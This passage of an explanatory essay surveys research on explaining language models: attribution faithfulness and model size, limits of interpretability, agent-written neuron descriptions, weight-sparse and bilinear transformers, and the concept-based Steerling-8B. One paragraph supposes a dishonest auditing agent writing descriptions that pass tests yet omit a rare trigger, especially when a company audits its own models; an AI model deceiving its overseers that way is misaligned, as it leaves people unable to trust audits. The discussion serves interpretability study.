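| MNLI | 0.785 / 0.823 | – |
| e-SNLI | 0.726 / 0.778 | 0.282 / 0.256 |
| CoS-e | 0.304 / 0.391 | 0.233 / 0.230 |

Heyen and colleagues conclude that measured faithfulness rises with model size while agreement with people does not. With standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03, only the rise on CoS-e is clearly larger than chance variation. Part of the rise may also come from confidence, since a higher probability for the model's answer can fall further when words are removed. The researchers note that the measure can also underrate a correct explanation, because removing words from two unrelated sentences usually leaves two unrelated sentences, and the prediction may not change.

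They take the flat overlap with people as a sign that LIME's explanations don't match the model's internal process. The overlap can't establish that, because a model may reach the right answer from words a person would not have chosen. *ICE* (2026) tested attributions on seven language models. It compared agreement with people to faithfulness in three of them and found no correlation.

The pattern is no clearer in larger models. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, cite a comparison of a 13-billion-parameter model with a 355-million-parameter one that found no clear effect of size on faithfulness. The results depended mainly on the dataset and the attribution method. Attribution methods can also be biased towards certain positions. Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers on random sequences of commas and full stops with random labels, so no position could matter,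 yet in one classifier the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token.

*ICE* describes a similar failure on real tasks. In 18 of 56 English tests that deleted tokens, the attributions did worse than chance. Most of these were gradient attributions, which gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. How tokens were removed also mattered, and for most models its effect reversed between short and long reviews. Differences this large between methods and texts would make a modest effect of model size hard to detect.

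One kind of explanation, the counterfactuals that models write about their own predictions, improves with model size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of 11.9 percentage points in faithfulness, after controlling for dataset, model family and prompt. In a second analysis, each doubling multiplied the odds of a faithful explanation by about two. At that rate, if a model's explanations were faithful half the time, a model twice as large would reach about 67%, and one four times as large about 80%.

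Such an explanation also takes little compute to check, because a single run on the edited input shows whether the prediction changes, whereas LIME needs 5,000 runs. But a model may be good at finding an edit that works without showing how it made its original decision.

### Is scale an intrinsic barrier?

Tan and Liu (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, argue that better methods won't remove the difficulty. A large model can be in an effectively infinite number of states, while people have a finite stock of concepts. Most explanations rely on a much smaller model, such as a linear surrogate or a decision tree, and Tan and Liu doubt that one can faithfully explain a model with a trillion parameters. Researchers can use a larger model as the explainer, but then they have to explain that model too. Tan and Liu also argue that abilities such as learning from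 examples in the prompt arise from the whole network, so studying its parts can't account for them.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in *AI Frontiers*, makes a similar objection. It points to more than a decade of research with limited practical results and suggests that the word "mechanistic" misleads people into expecting something like clockwork.

The claim about smaller explainers is true of a complete account of a language model. If a model has memorised a million unrelated facts, no description that leaves most of them out can predict every answer. But the claim doesn't hold for all networks. The clock-arithmetic network has more than 200,000 weights, but training had spread a simple rule over them, and a few frequencies and a trigonometric identity describe its method well enough to predict which changes break it. How much of a language model consists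 of such rules and how much of separate facts is an empirical question that can't be settled by counting parameters.

Most people who ask for an explanation want to understand one behaviour. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's choice between "has" and "have". Bayat Makou and colleagues even traced a simple form of learning from the prompt, the continuation of a repeated sequence, to a shared set of connections.

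These circuits are small because they answer narrow questions. The 200 neurons explain why the model prefers one verb to another, with every other neuron fixed at its average activation. The other neurons still help to produce a grammatical sentence, but they do much the same for singular and plural subjects, so they cancel out of the comparison. The figure of 286,000 neurons from inneratom-ai covers the whole prediction, without comparing it to an alternative. Both figures can be right, and the difference between them shows how much a well-chosen comparison reduces the number of neurons an explanation needs.

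An auditor can't always choose a comparison. The question "Why did the model refuse this request and accept that one?" has a natural one, but "Could any request make this model reveal a customer's data?" does not, because it covers every input and every part of the model that might contribute. Tan and Liu's argument is much stronger for questions like the second. They propose basing trust more on extensive testing than on understanding, but tests also cover only the inputs that someone tries.

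### Can AI agents do the reading?

The largest Gemma 3 model has 1.33 million neurons, or about 2.7 million poles. At ten minutes per pole, describing them all would take one person about 220 working years. At an assumed price of 10 cents per pole, an agent could describe them all for about $270,000, and thousands of copies could work at once.

In 2023, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues wrote in *FIND* that describing the parts of ever larger models would almost certainly require automated tools. By 2026 these tools existed. For example, Tigges and colleagues used agents to write their descriptions, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to choose neurons. Cammarata presents experiments run by many agents as a main reason to study networks directly.

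Tan and Liu's regress applies here, since nobody fully understands the agents either. But researchers can check an agent's description without understanding the agent. If it writes that a neuron responds to Colorado, they can feed the model new passages and compare the prediction with the recorded activations. The activations are numbers, so no further explainer has to interpret them. *FIND* adds another check by testing the explainer on functions whose correct descriptions researchers already know. Schwettmann and colleagues found that an agent built on a 2023 language model could often work out a function's overall structure but missed local details.

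Beyond the texts in the test, we have to trust the agent's descriptions, and the agent is itself a model that needs explaining. A mistaken or dishonest agent could write descriptions that hold on every text in the test but omit a rare trigger. Using a second model as the judge helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent. These risks matter most when the agent and the model under study are versions of the same system, as they may be when a company audits its own models.

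Agents also leave a human reader with 2.7 million descriptions. Someone has to select the few that are relevant to a particular output and explain how those neurons work together, which descriptions of single neurons don't show. An agent can do this too, but its summary needs separate tests.

### How much of a large model do people understand?

Jacob Hilton's estimate, less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and Cammarata's figure of about 90% for neuron poles with one main job measure different things, though they seem to contradict each other. Cammarata asks whether a person can say what a neuron is for, while Hilton's research group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asks for an account of the whole computation. Hilton also wrote that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's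 report.

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that had learned simple tasks with sequences of numbers. The largest one the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. If Hilton's 0.01% referred to parameters, it would amount to 100 million parameters in a trillion-parameter model, which looks generous by ARC's standard.

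In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given in August, Hilton (2026) proposed a test of understanding at this level. One task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The usual way to estimate a network's loss, or how often it is wrong, is to run it on random sequences. If it errs 1% of the time, 10,000 samples typically give an estimate within about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who understood the network should be able to estimate its loss from the weights alone, at least as accurately as sampling does and with no more computing. Hilton reports that this can be surprisingly difficult even for these tiny networks.

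The test is much more demanding than predicting when a neuron fires or finding the connections behind one behaviour. A bank doesn't need to pass it to explain a refusal. The test is closer to what an auditor needs to find rare failures, which random samples may miss entirely.

The 432-parameter network is also evidence that scale is not the whole problem. It takes almost no compute to run and its weights would fit on one printed page, but it is still difficult to explain how those weights act together.

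## If a model is built with fewer interactions, does explaining it get easier?

If even ARC's 432-parameter network is hard to explain because of joint effects, a network built with fewer of them should be easier to explain. Any loss in performance would show how much the original network relied on joint effects.

Building models with fewer interactions works well on tabular data. Models without any interactions lost only a few points of accuracy, and a verifier could find their smallest sufficient explanations. Language needs interactions, because "not" should raise the score of "bad" and lower the score of "good", which a sum of separate word scores can't do. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models designed to be interpretable, describes purely additive models as insufficient for complex language tasks. Researchers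 have therefore tried milder restrictions, such as limiting the number of inputs to each neuron, allowing only pairwise interactions within a layer, or making only the model's last step additive.

### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron takes every number in the residual stream as input. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number kept over the first half of training. A neuron with four inputs has at most 16 Möbius terms, while one with 2,048 inputs, the usual width of these models, could have $2^{2048}$.

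The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it with the rest of the network fixed at its average activations. A circuit's nodes are neurons and the individual numbers that layers read and write, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

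When a sparse and a dense model predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task. The edge counts may overstate the difference between the models, because the search removed nodes and not individual edges, so each node left in a dense circuit keeps its edges to nearly every other node it could connect to, whether or not they matter.

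The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP responds to both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Working out a circuit like this took about a day.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. If this explanation is right, a long enough list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This supports the explanation more strongly than the circuit's small size does, because the explanation predicted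 a failure on inputs the researchers had not used to find it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. Its comparisons include a sparse and a dense model trained on the same collection of simple stories.

### Removing the activation function

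Without the SiLU function, a modern neuron's activation is just the product of its two weighted sums, $(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$. A layer of such neurons is called bilinear. Suppose we want to know how much the layer adds in some direction $z$ of the residual stream, such as the direction that makes a particular word more likely. If neuron $k$ writes the vector $w_k$, the answer is

$$\sum_k (z \cdot w_k)(g_k \cdot x)(u_k \cdot x) = x^\top Q x = \sum_i Q_{ii}x_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} 2Q_{ij}x_ix_j,$$

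where $Q = \tfrac12\sum_k (z \cdot w_k)(g_k u_k^\top + u_k g_k^\top)$. With a baseline of 0, the interaction between $x_i$ and $x_j$ is $2Q_{ij}x_ix_j$, and all interactions among three or more numbers are zero. SPEX has to search for interactions again for every input, but the matrix $Q$ gives them for all inputs at once.

A single bilinear neuron can compute XOR. With $g = u = (1, -1)$, it outputs $(x_1 - x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2x_1x_2$, which has the same coefficients, 1, 1 and −2, as XOR in the earlier table. The ReLU network for XOR was consistent with two different algorithms, but two bilinear layers that compute the same function always have the same $Q$, even if their weights differ. With 20 inputs, $Q$ has 210 distinct entries, so 210 well-chosen runs are enough to determine the whole function. Determining a general function of 20 yes-or-no inputs takes more than a million runs.

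For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, however, $Q$ has 8.4 million distinct entries for each direction $z$. To shorten the description, researchers rewrite it using the eigenvectors $v_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of $Q$:

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_k \lambda_k (v_k \cdot x)^2.$$

Each term measures how strongly the input matches one pattern $v_k$, with either sign. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few patterns describe nearly everything the layer does in direction $z$. Michael Pearce and colleagues found this structure in image classifiers and small language models in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They used the patterns to design images that fool a classifier, and found small circuits in language models from the weights alone.

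This restriction worsens performance surprisingly little. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer of Google compared several kinds of MLP in a model with about 220 million parameters. The loss on new text was 1.677 with ReLU neurons, 1.648 with bilinear ones and 1.636 with the SiLU version.

Language models can still build interactions among three or more inputs by stacking bilinear layers, so we can't conclude that they hardly need such interactions. A second bilinear layer multiplies the products from the first, which allows interactions among four inputs, and ten layers allow interactions among 1,024. The attention steps between layers add more interactions. The matrix $Q$ makes each MLP layer easier to explain, but it doesn't explain how the layers work together.

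### Routing outputs through named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training gives post-hoc methods nothing they can rely on. Training rewards only accurate predictions. It doesn't require internal representations to match human concepts, teach the model what a missing word means, or make the slope at an input a good guide to the effect of larger changes. Post-hoc methods assume that some such structure exists and try to recover it. For example, a probe, which is a classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations, can succeed even if the model never uses that information.

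Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a readable structure, but one can still develop, as it did in the clock-arithmetic network. The researchers at Guide Labs, the company behind the paper, prefer to create the structure during training rather than rely on it developing on its own.

Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64. Just before the output, a concept module splits the transformer's final activations $h$ into three parts:

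$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

The first sum covers 33,732 named concepts, where $k_i$ is the strength of a concept and $K_i$ is its direction. The second covers 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The score of an output token $y$ is $h \cdot W_y$, where $W_y$ is a fixed vector for that token, so a named concept contributes exactly $k_i K_i \cdot W_y$. This gives a list of contributions like the loan table, with at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

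The researchers got the concept names by having a language model tag 44 million passages and then grouping the tags into concepts. They trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus with these concepts, and Steerling-8B learned to activate the ones assigned to each passage. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted the words most associated with the concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names other people had written averaged 3.50.

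Training with masks also helps with attributing the model's output to parts of its input. Masking a word to see what changes gives the model a familiar kind of input, whereas zeros or deleted words may be unfamiliar. But Steerling-8B's attributions use integrated gradients, whose path from the mask to the word passes through numerical mixtures of the two. Training included only the two ends of this path, although Madsen and colleagues describe it as a path of states the model was trained on. Masking the word and running the model again would avoid the mixtures.

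### What the restrictions cost

| Restriction | Largest models tested | Performance | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most weights are zero | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Equal to a dense model, given enough compute | 100–1,000 times as much |
| No activation function in MLPs | About 220 million parameters for performance; small models for explanations | Loss of 1.648, against 1.636 with SiLU | About the same |
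| Named concepts before the output | 8 billion parameters | Average of 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 57.8% for six similar-sized models | Concept module is about 4% of parameters; labelling the corpus is extra |

Sparse models take extra compute partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, which an H100 does about 16 times as fast as other arithmetic. The extra compute therefore doesn't directly measure how much a model needs dense connections. Gao and colleagues think that better software and training methods would help, but that even specialised hardware could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones. In their experiments, increasing the width while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both performance and interpretability, but they have not yet managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

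The benchmark gap for Steerling-8B is also hard to interpret. The six comparison models, released between 2023 and early 2025, used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B had a higher average score than two of them, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B. Its training data contained relatively little mathematics and code, and too many tokens were masked late in pretraining, which lowered its scores on some knowledge and reasoning tests. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five similar models.

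Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison between models that differ only in whether they have a concept module. They report that the module adds a small, fixed penalty across three orders of magnitude of compute. However, the compute budgets of the models with and without the module overlap over only about a tenfold range. The paper also includes no 8-billion-parameter model without the module, so the claim that the penalty stays small at that size is an extrapolation.

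Labelling the corpus takes little compute compared with training Steerling-8B. Running the 0.6-billion-parameter labelling model over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 2.4% of the training compute.

### Where does the complexity go?

A restricted model may do the difficult part of its computation somewhere the explanation doesn't cover. In Steerling-8B, an ordinary 32-layer transformer computes the strength of every concept. If it activates a concept for "legal risk", the concept module shows exactly how the concept affects the next word, but not which combination of earlier words and neurons activated it. Madsen and colleagues promise correct answers to specific questions about inputs and concepts, but explicitly don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

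Some of the output also bypasses the named concepts. Earlier models that used only named concepts often lost accuracy because those concepts left out information the task required. Later designs added a channel for the missing information, a change that Gao, Meng and colleagues describe as giving up some fidelity for better performance. Steerling-8B has two such channels, the unnamed concepts and the remainder $\varepsilon$.

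The three parts always add up to $h$ because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. One could write any model's final activations as an exact sum in the same way, using any list of directions. The sum is informative here because training keeps $\varepsilon$ small, partly by randomly dropping it so that the model learns to work without it.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the output before instruction training and 89.3% after it. These figures include the unnamed concepts and use the absolute value of each contribution. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1. The concepts' share is then 10/11, or 91%, even though their contributions cancel and the final score of 1 equals the remainder.

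The researchers kept the remainder because removing it from a model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half its advantage over guessing.

A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The numbers would still correctly predict the effect of changing the concept's strength, but an auditor looking for gender in the list of concepts would not find it.

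During pretraining, the researchers often replaced the model's concept strengths with the labels, so those strengths couldn't carry hidden information. They phased this out in later training because labels aren't available when people use the model. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but this doesn't stop a named concept from carrying extra information. The measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

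Giving a concept its own direction doesn't guarantee that the model responds to that direction either. After pretraining, the researchers added concept directions to the activations in earlier layers to steer the text towards each concept. About a third of the concepts never activated, however strong the steering. After they trained the model specifically to respond, the average score for expressing the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

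The sparse transformers remain complex too, although their complexity is easier to see. The main parts of the bracket circuit use 6 channels, but 283 edges connect these channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. In harder tasks, a concept is often still spread over several nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network, or that much wider models would remove it.

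### Does explaining a small model explain a large one?

Even a fully explained sparse model is a different model from the one people use. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense networks learn similar circuits, so that researchers who find a circuit in one will know what to look for in the other. They found that the two kinds of model have trouble with largely the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. Both also made the bracket mistake. But similar errors don't prove that the circuits are the same. Different circuits could fail in the same way, because averaging over a long text weakens any one signal.

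A more direct approach is to train the sparse model to match a particular dense one. Gao and colleagues added bridges, which translate activations between the two models before every attention step and MLP. Training required text predictions to stay accurate when activations passed from one model to the other partway through. The researchers then changed one node in the sparse model, which records the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

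These tests show that the bridge can find a direction that controls the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model computes the answer through the same steps as the sparse model. The dense and sparse models had only four layers, so it is also unclear whether the method would work on a large model.

Gao and colleagues say it would be infeasible to explain a leading model completely in this way. They propose building interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, a 2020 model, and using bridges to study narrow but important behaviours in large models, such as deception or refusal. A sparse model built for one such behaviour would be smaller and need less compute, but its explanation would cover only the chosen kind of text. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Even a sparse version would then have a circuit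 too large for a person to read.

Madsen and colleagues avoid the problem of transfer by proposing that people use the interpretable model itself. A bank could do this if a model as capable as Steerling-8B were good enough for its purpose. The bank would then have an exact list of how much each concept contributed to each output, but it would still need post-hoc methods to find out why the transformer activated those concepts.
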